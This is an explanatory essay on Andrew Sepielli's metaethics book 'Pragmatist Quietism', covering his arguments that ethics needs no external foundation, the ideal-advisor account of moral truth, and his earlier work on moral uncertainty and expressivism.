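# Andrew Sepielli's "Pragmatist Quietism: A Meta-Ethical System"

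## What the book asks and what kind of dispute it takes ethics to be

In *Pragmatist Quietism: A Meta-Ethical System* (Oxford University Press, 2022), Andrew Sepielli of the University of Toronto argues that there are objective ethical truths, and that nothing outside ethics supports or could undermine them.

Normative ethics is the study of what is right, wrong, good or bad, and why. Metaethics is the study of the status of ethics, including whether it has objective truths and how anyone could know them. The book is a work of metaethics, though one of its main conclusions is that most of what metaethicists discuss has no bearing on normative ethics.

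Objectivism is the view that some ethical truths do not depend on anyone's approval or disapproval. In *Ethics has no foundation*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Sepielli gives the example that torture is wrong because it hurts people a lot, not because people disapprove of it. An objectivist does not have to think that moral views are innate, that all cultures share them, or that a few principles without exceptions cover all of morality. Sepielli thinks some people reject objectivism only because they confuse it with one of these other claims.

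### What would count as a foundation

A foundation, in Sepielli's sense, is support for ethical claims that comes from outside ethics. On the utilitarian view, actions are right to the extent that they promote overall well-being. This single principle explains a great deal, including why to give to the poor and why not to punch a neighbour, but it is not a foundation, because utilitarianism is itself a moral theory. Suppose a sceptic repeats David Hume's point that no one can rationally infer an "ought" from an "is". If a utilitarian replied that we can infer what we ought to do from the fact that it promotes well-being, because utilitarianism is true, the sceptic could fairly object that this reply relies on another "ought".

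A causal theory of reference, from the philosophy of language, is a better candidate for a foundation. On this theory, a word refers to whatever regulates people's use of it. The comings and goings of cats regulate the use of "cat", so "cat" refers to cats. Some philosophers have argued that "good" likewise refers to whichever property, or cluster of properties, regulates our use of it, and that anything with that property is good. This argument derives an ethical conclusion from a claim about words in general. Sepielli points out that the theory also has consequences for what "cat" means, whereas utilitarianism has consequences only for right and wrong. He treats this greater generality as a sign that a theory could serve as a foundation.

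Metaphysics supplies other candidates for a foundation. Philippa Foot and other neo-Aristotelians hold that a good human being is no more mysterious than a well-functioning kidney, and that goodness is therefore part of the natural world. Sepielli counts the bare claim that an act is wrong if and only if God forbids it as one more moral theory rather than a foundation, since people would have to argue within ethics about whether God's forbidding something matters morally. But a believer who added a metaphysics of God's nature might be offering a foundation.

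Sceptics about ethics often assume that it needs a foundation and lacks one. Some hold that moral properties would be too strange to exist, others that moral words fail to refer to anything. Many defenders of ethics also assume that it needs a foundation and try to supply one, for instance by identifying moral properties with natural ones, or by arguing that merely being an agent commits a person to certain moral conclusions. Sepielli thinks both sides are wrong to assume this. His position is quietism, the view that only considerations that matter ethically bear on which ethical views to accept. These include pain, freedom and equality, but not what the word "good" refers to. A quietist can still argue for moral conclusions, but every such argument will contain at least one moral premise, and there is no further proof of the moral premises as a whole.

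### What earlier quietists left unexplained

Quietism predates Sepielli's 2022 book. Wodak (2016), in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, names Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon as its main recent defenders. The view is attractive because hardly anyone facing a difficult moral decision consults a theory of reference. But it is hard to see how what is right could be independent of what "right" means, or how whether goodness exists could make no difference to whether anything is good. Sepielli complains that earlier quietists never explained how their view could be true, and that some of them barely tried.

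Parfit held that moral features exist only in a "non-ontological" sense, meaning that there are moral truths but no part of reality corresponds to them and makes them true. He gave examples of other things that exist in this way, and added that such things are not in space and time. Sepielli thinks this leaves the obvious questions open: whether anything makes these truths true, how they can be truths if nothing does, and why morality should differ here from fields whose truths do correspond to some part of reality.

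Scanlon divided inquiry into domains, such as physics, mathematics and ethics. In his view, a domain's standards settle the facts within it, provided the results do not conflict with the statements of another domain, and there are plenty of objective truths by the standards of ethics. Sepielli objects that Scanlon never explains why the criteria for truth should vary between domains.

A committed quietist could answer, perhaps rightly, that these questions assume the picture of truth that quietism rejects. But opponents of quietism have raised the same problem, so it is not only a writer with a replacement to offer who makes this complaint. McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, argues that Scanlon's defence at best relocates the metaphysical questions about reasons. Wodak argues that if quietism were true, people could create reasons from nothing, which no one who believes in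 objective reasons should accept. Sepielli writes for readers who already find quietism appealing and want an "explanation how" more than an "argument that", and his explanation starts with the kind of dispute that ethics is.

### Deep and superficial inquiry

Sepielli begins from two features of ethical debate that people can notice without any philosophical theory: the influence of ethical beliefs on motive and feeling, and a distinction between deep and superficial inquiry. In *Précis of Pragmatist Quietism*, a summary of the book for a symposium in the journal Analysis, he defines deep inquiry as inquiry that produces beliefs that influence the thinker's non-conceptual representations and guide action as a map does. Superficial inquiry produces beliefs without these effects. "Superficial" is a technical term here and does not mean "unimportant".

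A non-conceptual representation, such as a visual experience or an imagined scene, depicts the world without describing it. In *Pragmatism and Metaethics*, Sepielli illustrates the difference with the emperor Caligula. If a book described one of Caligula's acts as "an evil deed", a philosopher who thinks nothing is evil would have to call the description false, but could accept a painting of the act as perfectly accurate. An earlier paper, *Moral Realism Without Moral Metaphysics*, gives an example of a belief that does change how someone pictures the world. Two physicists watch a ball roll round a banked curve and imagine what it will do when it leaves the curve. Because they disagree about physics, the Aristotelian expects to see the ball keep curving, while the post-Newtonian expects to see it go straight.

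The comparison with maps comes from the same paper. A map of a country helps anyone who wants to get anywhere in it, while a list of directions helps only people who want to go where the directions lead. A belief guides action in a map-like way when it is useful across a wide range of goals. Beliefs can also influence people without being useful in this way, and Sepielli calls that kind of influence "direct".

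The distinction between deep and superficial discussions is psychological. It depends on how a conclusion affects the thinker's other mental states and conduct, and one can apply it without deciding whether rightness exists or what "right" refers to. It applies to episodes of inquiry rather than sentences, so the same moral sentence can appear in a deep discussion on one occasion and a superficial one on another.

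### The four combinations

Some ethical disputes are deep and some are superficial, and the same goes for disputes that have nothing to do with ethics.

| | Deep | Superficial |
|---|---|---|
| Not ethical | Are there socks in the drawer? | Is the man going round the squirrel? |
| Ethical | Was Woodworth "no damned good"? | Is utilitarianism true? |

A dispute about whether a drawer contains socks is the easy case. The people who disagree expect to see different things when they open it, and the right answer is useful to someone getting dressed, packing a suitcase or looking for an empty drawer.

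Sepielli takes the squirrel example from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man chases a squirrel around a tree, and James and his companions argue about whether he is going round the squirrel. Some say he isn't, because he is always behind the animal, while others say he is, because he is first to the north of it, then to the west, the south and the east. As Sepielli notes, the two sides do have different beliefs. But neither belief changes how anyone thinks the scene looks, sounds or smells, and neither helps anyone get what they want. Someone tired of the argument could end it by saying what they mean by "going round".

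Selim Woodworth led one of the teams sent to rescue the Donner Party, a group of emigrants trapped by snow on the way to California in the winter of 1846–47. The historian Bernard DeVoto blamed the rescue's failure partly on Woodworth's being "no damned good". In 1984, Nicholas Sturgeon used the case against Gilbert Harman, who had argued that moral facts do not help explain anything. Sepielli agrees with Sturgeon that, in this context, whether Woodworth was "no damned good" looks like as substantive a question as one about his military record. Anyone who had known about his character beforehand could have predicted the failure and chosen someone else.

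More ordinary examples work the same way. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Pragmatist Quietism in Meta-Ethics*, Sepielli imagines two friends disagreeing about whether a bar will be full of "assholes" that evening, where the answer depends on the date of a radio station's promotion. In the earlier paper, the moral belief that a certain Zelda behaves like a jerk at parties guides people as a map does. It is useful for avoiding her, ruining an enemy's party by bringing her along, staying late to watch the fireworks, or keeping her company because no one else will.

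By contrast, the world will look, smell and sound the same whether utilitarianism is true or false. Sepielli observes that accepting it changes people's ultimate goals rather than helping them reach those goals. The trolley problem, which Sepielli discusses on the podcast Elucidations, is a similar case. People who disagree about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one can agree completely about the trolley, the tracks and who will die.

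Sepielli claims that the questions of normative ethics resemble the squirrel dispute more than the socks example, but he qualifies this at once. People don't think a serious moral question could go either way, and they can't settle one by stipulation. If two people disagree about whether a newspaper would be right to bury a story in order to stop a candidate from winning, one of them cannot end the dispute by declaring that "right" means "maximises well-being". Sepielli attributes this difference to the influence of moral beliefs on motivation, praise and blame. As a first approximation, he takes moral disputes to be significant but not substantive. His finished theory replaces talk of substance with claims about the values that holding a belief can have.

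### Why ethics looks like a matter of opinion

Harman wrote of a "problem with ethics", and many people who have never read him also sense one. Ethics does not look thoroughly objective the way microbiology and mathematics do. Sepielli thinks objectivists should explain this difference and have not done so.

Sepielli's own explanation, as he sets it out for Marshall, uses all four boxes. Deep disputes seem to have objectively right answers and superficial ones do not, inside ethics and outside it. But when people ask whether there are right answers about animals or clothing, they are thinking of deep disputes. No one concludes from the squirrel argument that there is no truth about squirrels or motion. When people ask whether there are right answers in ethics, they think of utilitarianism or the trolley problem, because these questions affect what we do and how we feel and so seem serious.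 We then class these questions with factual disputes, notice that they lack the usual signs of a right answer, and count this as evidence against right answers in ethics as a whole.

The diagnosis fits the fact that people who call morality subjective seldom doubt that there is an answer about the crowd at the bar. Sceptics explain why ethics looks like a matter of opinion by saying that it is one, and the diagnosis takes away this advantage by giving Sepielli another explanation. But it does not refute the sceptics, who could accept every step and add that superficial ethical disputes look as if they have no right answers because they have none. Sepielli therefore needs a separate argument that there are right answers.

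### Moral beliefs when the other facts are in

Sepielli also raises the worry that the Woodworth case may not be a deep ethical dispute at all. The belief that Woodworth was a bad man helps someone who knows little else about him predict his behaviour. But it seems to add nothing for someone who already knows his tendencies in non-moral terms, and who could predict just as well while believing he was a good man. The moral belief may therefore have been only a convenient fiction that stood in for missing information.

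One reply is that the same holds for beliefs no one regards as fictions. A person could get around a room by thinking about flat, supported surfaces and never about tables, and Sepielli does not take this to show that thoughts about tables fail to represent the world. The more important reply accepts the sceptic's observation and uses it. People typically ask fundamental ethical questions when they already have the non-moral facts. They ask whether an act is right given that it maximises well-being, and the answer adds nothing to anyone's mental map. The same is true of non-ethical questions when the underlying facts are already settled. Suppose someone believes that a shop at Bathurst and College in Toronto sells coffee and pastries and little else, and has tables where people sit with their laptops. The further thought that it is a coffee shop neither helps nor hurts them. We call the question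 of whether it is a coffee shop silly and the one about well-being serious, but both are related to the underlying facts in the same way.

This seems to me the right place to draw the line, and it has a price.

Most actual moral arguments mix deep and superficial questions. People who disagree about whether a war is just usually also disagree about its likely casualties, and that part of the argument is deep. The same discussion can be deep for a participant who lacks the facts and superficial for one who has them. Sepielli's conclusions about superficial inquiry therefore apply to moral argument only once the participants have set their factual disagreements aside.

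Emotions give more reason to doubt that ethical disputes are superficial. Ethical beliefs seem especially likely to shape what people feel, and some philosophers hold that emotions are non-conceptual representations, which can be accurate or inaccurate. If they are right, accepting utilitarianism could change how a person non-conceptually represents the world even with every non-moral fact fixed, and the dispute about utilitarianism would no longer be clearly superficial. Sepielli mentions this as a possible way for pragmatists to defend moral truth, but notes that most philosophers who think emotions represent the world believe they do so through concepts. The book does not depend entirely on this point, since Sepielli devotes part of a later chapter to what would follow if superficial ethical disputes did offer a chance to represent the world accurately.

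## Why nothing outside ethics matters, and how ethics still has right answers

Sepielli identifies three ways a belief can be good to hold, all of which people associate with getting the world right. He calls these "truthy" values, and they are unrelated to the "truth values" true and false in logic.

Predictive value is the value of foreseeing what one will experience. In an example from Sepielli's handbook chapter, someone who believes that a bucket has a hole in it expects water to run out. General-practical value is the value of guiding action, as a map does, whatever the person's goals are. The belief about the hole helps someone who wants to carry water choose another bucket, and it would equally help someone who wanted to ruin a carpet. Representational value is the value of simply "mirroring nature". If velociraptors had feathers, someone who believes they did has a more accurate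 picture of them than someone who doesn't, even if neither ever uses the information.

### The argument for quietism

The argument concerns superficial ethical disputes, such as the one about utilitarianism. Their conclusions neither change how people picture the world nor guide people as a map does.

1. Superficial ethical disputes offer no truthy value. Accepting one answer rather than another does not make anyone better at predicting experience, better equipped to pursue whatever goals they have, or more accurate about the world.
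2. Metaphysics, semantics and the theory of rationality could bear on which ethical beliefs to accept only by bearing on the truthy value of accepting them.
3. So these fields have no bearing on which ethical beliefs to accept, or on whether to accept any.

The first premise follows almost directly from the meaning of "superficial" for predictive and general-practical value, but it is harder to defend for representational value. A realist could say that a belief in utilitarianism mirrors a fact about rightness even if it changes nobody's expectations and helps nobody achieve their aims. Sepielli replies that no answer in such a dispute mirrors the world "in any robust sense that is worth caring about". The squirrel case gives this some support, since hardly anyone thinks James's companions missed something valuable if they failed to discover the true nature of going round. But the first premise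 depends on this comparison, and a realist who thinks moral facts are worth knowing for their own sake will not accept it.

The second premise works by elimination. Pain and freedom bear on what to do because they matter ethically, but whether a word refers or a property belongs to the natural order does not matter ethically. These questions could bear on an ethical belief only by helping to show whether it describes the world correctly, and the first premise rules that out.

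### Error theory and Anscombe's "ought"

Error theorists hold that every claim that something is right or wrong is false, because the world contains no moral properties. If a metaphysician proved that there is no such property as wrongness, an error theorist would infer that torture is not wrong, but Sepielli would infer nothing about torture. In his view, for things to be right or wrong, the world needs only happiness and unhappiness, freedom and tyranny, and so on, not "little moral doodads".

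Error theorists object that moral beliefs misrepresent the world. But if accuracy was never at stake, giving up those beliefs gains no accuracy and loses whatever good they do by leading people to act well. Sepielli therefore calls it unwise to give up all ethical beliefs. He also told Marshall that disputes about whether moral properties exist offer no truthy value, for the same reason that disputes about utilitarianism offer none. He therefore doesn't have to rule on the error theorist's metaphysics.

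Sepielli reads Elizabeth Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) as arguing from language against consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right. On this reading, consequentialism is not a plausible theory of anything as specific as justice, and is at best a theory of what we morally ought to do. But Anscombe argues that the moral "ought" has no sense, so there is nothing we morally ought to do. Sepielli replies that whether a word has sense is a semantic question, and that semantics could bear on fundamental ethics only if truthy values were at stake.

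Anscombe's claim that "ought" means nothing is more awkward for Sepielli than error theory. He expects many readers to agree that ethicists should not take "marching orders from semanticists", but still to find it mysterious how a word's lack of meaning could be irrelevant to what the word applies to. A false belief can lead someone to act well, but if "ought" means nothing, a person who thinks "I ought to help" may not have a belief at all, and Sepielli takes ethical judgments to be ordinary beliefs. He could answer that the thought plainly affects what people do and feel, whatever a theory of meaning implies about it, and that its ethical value comes from those effects. This answer defends the thought's value better than its status as a belief.

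The argument applies equally to philosophers who want to help ethics. Some naturalists favour either utilitarianism or the view that all reasons depend on desires, because they think it gives the most plausible reduction of moral properties to natural ones. Sepielli thinks they make the same mistake as the sceptics, since the plausibility of a reduction is no reason to accept a moral theory.

### Why he argues from value

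A shorter version of the argument starts from Sepielli's first approximation, that ethical disputes are not substantive. He compares them to the squirrel dispute and to the philosopher Karen Bennett's example of a dispute over whether a sour green apple drink in a martini glass is a martini. If ethical disputes are non-substantive in the same way, then nothing can show that an ethical belief gets the world wrong, which makes metaphysics and semantics irrelevant to ethics.

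Sepielli gives up this version because a non-substantive dispute seems, by definition, to have no right answer, and he thinks ethical disputes do have right answers.

The shorter version also threatens to undermine itself. By Sepielli's own test, debates about which disputes are substantive are superficial. They would then be non-substantive and have no right answers, so his own theory could not be the right answer. He compares this with a familiar objection to the verification criterion of meaning, which holds that a statement is meaningful only if experience or logic can verify it. The objection is that neither seems to verify the criterion itself.

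Sepielli's remaining worry is about the autonomy of ethics. Whether a dispute is substantive is a question for metaphysics or the philosophy of language. So if ethics were independent of those fields only because its disputes are non-substantive, its independence would depend on a metaphysical or semantic fact.

Values avoid the first problem because a thing can be good in one way and not in another. A basketball player can be a terrific passer but a terrible shooter. A belief can be a good guide to action without mirroring anything, so an ethical dispute can lack truthy value, as the squirrel dispute does, but have another kind of value that the squirrel dispute lacks. The self-refutation worry also eases, because a debate can lack truthy value and still have right answers.

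Talk of value less obviously secures the autonomy of ethics. To say that a belief has no representational value, one apparently has to say whether it represents, which looks like semantics again. Sepielli can reply that the question is which kinds of representation are worth having, and that this is a question about value. He told Marshall that philosophers reveal themselves as incipient pragmatists when they add phrases like "in the sense that matters" or "worth wanting" to words such as "truth" and "representation". He uses "worth caring about" in the same way in his first premise. Someone who thinks that a belief's representational value depends on whether it represents at all will still think that the claim about value rests on a semantic one.

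### How a moral belief can be true

Sepielli thinks ethical disputes matter for the same reason they seem to matter, which is that ethical beliefs influence motives and feelings. The value at stake is what he calls specifically ethical value, the value of doing the right thing for the right reason. He thinks this value explains why people have reason to take part in ethical debate, to do so carefully and with an open mind, and to prefer views that recommend kindness over those that recommend cruelty.

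Sepielli uses this value to build a kind of truth that belongs only to ethics. On his formulation, a moral belief is true so long as an "otherwise ideal advisor" who held it would advise all and only right actions. This advisor has true beliefs about everything non-evaluative and perfect powers of inference.

In the handbook chapter, Sepielli uses a dispute between a sadist and an opponent of sadism. Suppose a man asks two such advisors whether he should torment his dog to amuse some friends. Both know exactly how much the dog will suffer and how much the friends will laugh. They differ only in their view of causing pain for fun. The first believes it is wrong and tells him to leave the dog alone, and the second believes it is admirable and tells him to go ahead. On the definition, the first advisor's belief is a candidate for truth only if leaving the dog alone is right, which is what the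 man wanted to know.

So the definition of a true belief about what is right itself uses the word "right". The sadist can apply this definition too. He will judge that the second advisor recommends right actions and conclude that sadism is true. Showing that he has misapplied the definition would require the moral claim he rejects.

The definition is circular but still informative. It ties the truth of a moral belief to the belief's effects on conduct rather than to a match with some property in the world. It also keeps ethical truth independent of anyone's approval. Some philosophers define right action as whatever an ideally informed person would approve of or recommend. In Sepielli's definition, acts are right independently of the advisor's recommendations, and their rightness determines whether her belief is true.

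In this short form the definition has gaps. An advisor whose only moral belief was about cruelty could not recommend all and only right actions, because that belief does not cover matters such as tax evasion. The test therefore suits complete theories such as utilitarianism better than single judgments, unless "otherwise ideal" means that the advisor's other moral beliefs are already true. That reading would put still more ethics into the definition. Two theories that recommended the same acts for incompatible reasons would also both pass. Sepielli could exclude one of them by requiring the advisor to give the right reasons as well, since his account of specifically ethical value already mentions them.

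### Pragmatism as the answer to the circle

Critics can say that Sepielli has assumed value, which is what he had to explain. He responds by using value to explain everything else as well, or, in his words, by turning "the dangling explanandum into the universal explanans". An explanandum is what needs explaining, and an explanans is what explains it.

He calls this method pragmatism. In every field from physics to sports forecasting, a pragmatist decides what to believe based fundamentally on the value of believing it. A forecast that the home team will lose is worth accepting for its predictive value, and so is a theory in physics, which also has value because people with all sorts of aims can use it. The belief that sadism is wrong is worth accepting for its specifically ethical value. Ethics then needs no special treatment, because ethical beliefs are accepted on the same general basis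 as all others.

The rival method is representationalism, which guides belief fundamentally by evidence that the belief represents the world accurately. Sepielli regards it as the dominant approach in philosophy, shared by naturalists, error theorists and expressivists, who take ethical judgments to express attitudes. Pragmatists and representationalists need not disagree about any proposition, because they differ in the order of inquiry. A pragmatist who wants to know whether there are socks in the drawer will open it like anyone else. Sepielli explained to Marshall that people can guide a practice fundamentally by a consideration they consciously think about only in rare, reflective moments.

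Comforting false beliefs are an obvious difficulty, because they can make people happy, and happiness is a value. Sepielli's pragmatist is also guided by truthy values, which will usually count heavily against such beliefs. But whether truthy values always outweigh the comfort is itself a question about value, so a pragmatist could recommend some beliefs that a representationalist would reject.

Sepielli's case for preferring pragmatism starts from the observation that the dispute about the squirrel seems arbitrary and the dispute about utilitarianism does not. A representationalist would have to say that only the dispute about utilitarianism offers a chance to represent the world accurately. Sepielli thinks that the two are alike in this respect and that the difference between them is ethical. Once value explains why there are right answers in ethics, a unified theory should let it explain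 right answers elsewhere.

### Where this leaves him among pragmatists

Philosophers have used "pragmatism" for many positions. In the handbook chapter, which he wrote before the book, Sepielli sorts them by how much they give up of a view he calls archetypal realism. Archetypal realists care chiefly about whether a belief is correct, not whether it makes its holder happy. They expect an explanation of its correctness that comes from outside the belief's subject matter, or at least applies to every subject matter. They think this explanation will involve a relation between thought and the world, such as reference, and that the structure of the world must match the structure of the belief. On this view, the belief that Barry is tall is correct because there is a man, Barry, who has the property of being tall.

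William James's kind of pragmatism gives up only the matching structure. It holds that a belief is correct because of the good thoughts and practices it makes possible, so a belief about a hole in a bucket can be correct without any metaphysics of holes. Jürgen Habermas, in his account of morality, and Robert Brandom give up the relation between thought and world as well. For Habermas, a moral norm is valid if people would agree on it under the criteria that discussion itself imposes. For Brandom, the norms of giving and asking for reasons determine whether someone has used a concept correctly.

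Richard Rorty also gave up on explaining ethics from outside, and the chapter places quietism in this position. Rorty thought that supporters of human rights should educate people's sentiments instead of looking for philosophical foundations, partly because foundations are a poor way to win over opponents. John Dewey went further and treated moral rules as instruments to test and alter by their consequences, so correctness was no longer the main concern. Sepielli compares Dewey's ideal agent to a sunflower, which turns to the sun without first forming a view of where it is.

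Sepielli's position has changed. *Moral Realism Without Moral Metaphysics* offered what he called a "non-quietistic" explanation of how moral thought could represent the world accurately. In the handbook chapter, he is a quietist about fundamental ethics and says that its answers can have no general vindication, because such a vindication would have to show that they help people predict and control the world. The book does offer a general vindication, which is possible because it counts every kind of value, including the specifically ethical kind, whereas the chapter counted only prediction and control.

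### Begging the question

Sepielli admits that his argument begs the question against anyone who doubts that there are truths about value. He derives ethical truth from ethical value, and the irrelevance of metaphysics from a claim about representational value. "Question-begging is everyone's lot", he told Marshall, "or at least, the best lot one can hope for".

To support this, he appeals to the Agrippan trilemma, an ancient sceptical argument. Anyone who makes a positive claim and is repeatedly asked to justify it must leave something unexplained, assume what is in question, or go on giving justifications for ever. Only someone who withholds judgment about everything avoids this. Defenders of a theory of reference, for example, must explain how the word "reference" refers, and will probably use their own theory to do so. Sepielli does not think this circularity discredits them. A theory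 of a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) may vindicate itself in passing, so long as it also explains how people know mathematics and logic. He objects instead to a theory that leaves part of the world outside any general account. He thinks pragmatism avoids this fault because it covers biochemistry as well as ethics.

The comparison answers the charge of special pleading, because Sepielli does not exempt ethics from a standard that he applies elsewhere. It may not answer the sceptic, because a rival standard could be just as unified and just as good at vindicating itself. Suppose a philosopher vindicates all beliefs by their value but thinks that cruelty is the highest good. Like Sepielli, he accepts physics for its predictive value, but he accepts a moral belief when it would lead an otherwise ideal advisor to recommend all and only cruel acts. Holding this standard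 makes people crueller, so it passes its own test, and explanatory unity gives no reason to prefer Sepielli's standard.

Sepielli can say that the rival is mistaken because cruelty is bad. A quietist is entitled to this reply and should not expect to have anything to add from outside ethics. But then the moral premise decides between the two standards, and unity plays no part in the choice.

The unity is also looser than the single word "value" suggests. General-practical value serves people whatever their goals are, so the cruel philosopher has the same reason as everyone else to want an accurate map or a working physics. Specifically ethical value serves only those who do what is right, and he disputes what is right. A pragmatist who defends physics therefore appeals to something her opponent already wants, but when she defends the belief that sadism is wrong, she appeals to something the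 sadist rejects. People who say ethics needs a foundation were pointing partly to this difference, and it remains after Sepielli has brought both defences under one method.

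## Moral belief, moral uncertainty and moral knowledge

Sepielli wrote about how to act under normative uncertainty before he wrote about whether ethics has right answers. Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that remains even when a person knows the non-moral facts. For example, someone may know how a factory farm treats its pigs and still not know whether it is wrong to eat them.

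### Weighing moral views

In *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009) and his doctoral dissertation, *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'* (2010), Sepielli argues that people who are morally uncertain should weigh each moral view by their confidence in it and by how much is at stake if it is true, rather than simply act on the view they think most probable.

Suppose a woman is 80% confident that an act is better than refraining by 1 unit of moral value, and 20% confident that it is worse by 10 units. The act's expected advantage over refraining is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −10) = −1.2, so she should refrain even though the act is probably right.

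People already reason this way about non-moral facts. In his 2018 chapter *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, even though we would almost certainly be wasting the money. By the same reasoning, a modest chance that killing animals for food is seriously wrong might be enough reason to stop.

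The difficulty is that the 1 and the 10 in the woman's case come from rival moral views, which may not share a scale. If 10 units on the second view are worth only 1 unit on the first, the sum becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and she should go ahead. The asteroid case avoids this difficulty because, on every plausible moral view, a million dollars is trivial compared with the end of humanity.

Ted Lockhart proposed a general rule that treats each theory's best available act as equally right and each theory's worst as equally wrong. Sepielli objects that this imposes a comparison without establishing how the theories actually compare. Lockhart defended the rule as fair to the theories, but Sepielli replies that no one can treat a theory fairly or unfairly.

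Sepielli's own solution in 2009 used rankings that the rival views share. Suppose a shopper is sure that harmlessly raising farm workers' wages is slightly better than buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat, and that buying the alternative is far better than paying for cruelty to human beings. She doesn't know whether buying factory-farmed meat is morally like raising the wages or like paying for the cruelty. Both hypotheses include the same ranking, so Sepielli thought it could serve as a common scale.

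Sepielli now accepts Toby Ord and Brian Hedden's objection that two theories can agree about the proportions between gaps in value without agreeing about the size of those gaps. Suppose five acts are ranked by value, and the gaps between them are 1, 1, 10 and 10 on one theory and 10, 10, 1 and 1 on another. On both theories, the first two gaps are equal to each other, and so are the last two. But matching the theories on the first pair makes one unit of the first theory worth ten units of the second, while matching them on the last pair makes it worth a tenth of a unit.

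Sepielli's replacement is based on what the uncertain person has in mind. A student who learns about factory farming may come to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to people. She concludes that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to people might be less serious than she had supposed. Cruelty to people therefore keeps the same weight in both views she is considering, and Sepielli counts this comparison as part of the views themselves.

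This is convincing where one view revises the other. It helps less if someone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory of inviolable rights, since they may have no fixed point to carry over from one to the other. Sepielli allows that many comparisons may be impossible or too rough to be useful.

A person can also doubt the rule for weighing moral views, and then doubt any further rule for handling that doubt. Sepielli admits that someone uncertain at every level may have to take an unguided "leap of faith". He expects the higher rules to converge on the same acts, or at least to exclude some. He points out that anyone who offers a rule for factual uncertainty faces the same regress.

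### Whose confidence counts

If what people should do depended on their own confidence, fanatics could easily excuse what they do. Elizabeth Harman thinks normative uncertainty makes no difference to what people should do. She describes a father who refuses to teach his daughter to drive because he suspects driving is inconsistent with women's proper role, and argues that theories like Sepielli's may imply that his refusal is right in some sense.

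In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) replies that the relevant probabilities are epistemic probabilities, not the father's own degrees of confidence. A statement of epistemic probability expresses the speaker's confidence, but its truth does not depend on anyone's confidence. A woman who believes it is raining follows the rule "if it is raining, take an umbrella", not "if I believe it is raining, take an umbrella". Likewise, someone who half believes a moral view is guided by its epistemic probability, not by the fact that she half believes it. Sepielli puts the epistemic probability of the father's view at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role".

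Sepielli wants a theory of normative uncertainty mainly as a guide to action. Someone who aims to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can still make what looks like her best attempt. Harman holds that what she should do depends on which moral claims are actually correct. Sepielli objects that this gives her no guidance, since she doesn't know which claims those are.

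### A problem for expressivists

Degrees of confidence are easy to explain if moral judgments are beliefs. They are harder to explain for expressivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes more like desires. (The literature often calls this account of the judgments themselves "non-cognitivism".) In 2002 Michael Smith pointed out that moral judgments vary independently in confidence and in how important they take a wrong to be. A man may be almost certain that not paying his taxes is a minor wrong, and only suspect that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one. A desire has just one strength, which could represent his confidence or the importance of the wrong, but not both.

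In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that expressivists can meet this challenge by borrowing an idea from Mark Schroeder. On Schroeder's account, to think murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. This involves two attitudes, one inside the other, and each has its own strength. How strongly someone is for blaming represents confidence, and the severity of the blame represents importance. The man is strongly for blaming mildly in the case of taxes, and weakly for blaming severely in the case of chicken.

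Schroeder added the second attitude to deal with the Frege–Geach problem of explaining what moral words mean inside complex sentences such as negations. On his account, someone who thinks murder is not wrong is for *not* blaming for murder, which plainly conflicts with being for blaming. Sepielli argues that any version of expressivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also solve Smith's problem.

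Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, reply that being for something varies in ways that confidence does not. A person who becomes depressed may become less strongly for praising charity work but stay just as sure that charity work is right. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming murderers, because he thinks blame reduces happiness. People can also be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true, and it is hard to see how to compare the strength of a belief with the strength of a desire-like attitude.

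Confidence also has a maximum, certainty, but a desire can always be stronger. Sepielli set a maximum by analogy with probability. Just as people are certain that something or other will happen, they are fully for bearing some relation or other to an act. Bykvist and Olson show that, on this view, anyone less than certain that an act is wrong must be more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. They compare this to being more strongly for "being happy or not being happy" than for being happy, which seems absurd.

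The example of depression seems the hardest to answer, because it does not depend on how anyone sets the scale. Being for something must motivate if it is a desire-like attitude, but motivation can fade while conviction stays. Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, proposes that expressivists could instead understand moral doubt as the degree to which a person has conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. Makins counts it as an advantage that ambivalence varies with the strength of motivation, but the example of depression suggests that motivation can weaken without doubt growing.

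### From neutral realism to the book

In the book, Sepielli does not need the 2012 solution because he treats ethical judgments as ordinary beliefs. Confidence is then degree of belief, and importance is part of what a person believes. This view raises the question of whether ethical judgments represent the world, and his answer to it has changed.

The 2016 paper *Moral Realism Without Moral Metaphysics* defends a view that Sepielli calls neutral realism. Traditional realists begin with moral properties and use them to explain how moral thoughts can be accurate. Sepielli instead begins with an account of what makes any thought accurate and works toward moral properties. If the thought that lying is wrong is accurate, then the sentence "lying is wrong" is true, and if it is true, lying has the property of being wrong. The view is "neutral" because the argument does not depend on whether that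 property is natural.

Sepielli offers two accounts of accuracy. On the first, accurate thoughts are those that reliably support successful action across many goals, as a map does. On the second, they are those that can lead from one accurate non-conceptual representation to another. He imagines a football game where a drunk man screams profanities at the players. A spectator sees and hears him, thinks "this is wrong", and gets angry. If anger is a kind of non-conceptual representation, and an accurate one here, then the moral thought is accurate because it can lead the spectator from what he sees and hears to his anger.

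Even so, Sepielli described himself in the paper as "more of a quietist". He offered non-quietists a way to defend ethics without moral metaphysics, but denied that ethics needs such an explanation to be objective. Neutral realism also requires only that moral thoughts *can* represent the world accurately, and the book still allows this in deep disputes.

The real change in Sepielli's view concerns fundamental moral questions, whose answers add nothing to the mental map of someone who already knows the non-moral facts. In 2016 he said that moral thoughts could still represent the world despite this. In the book he concludes that accurate representation is not at stake in such questions.

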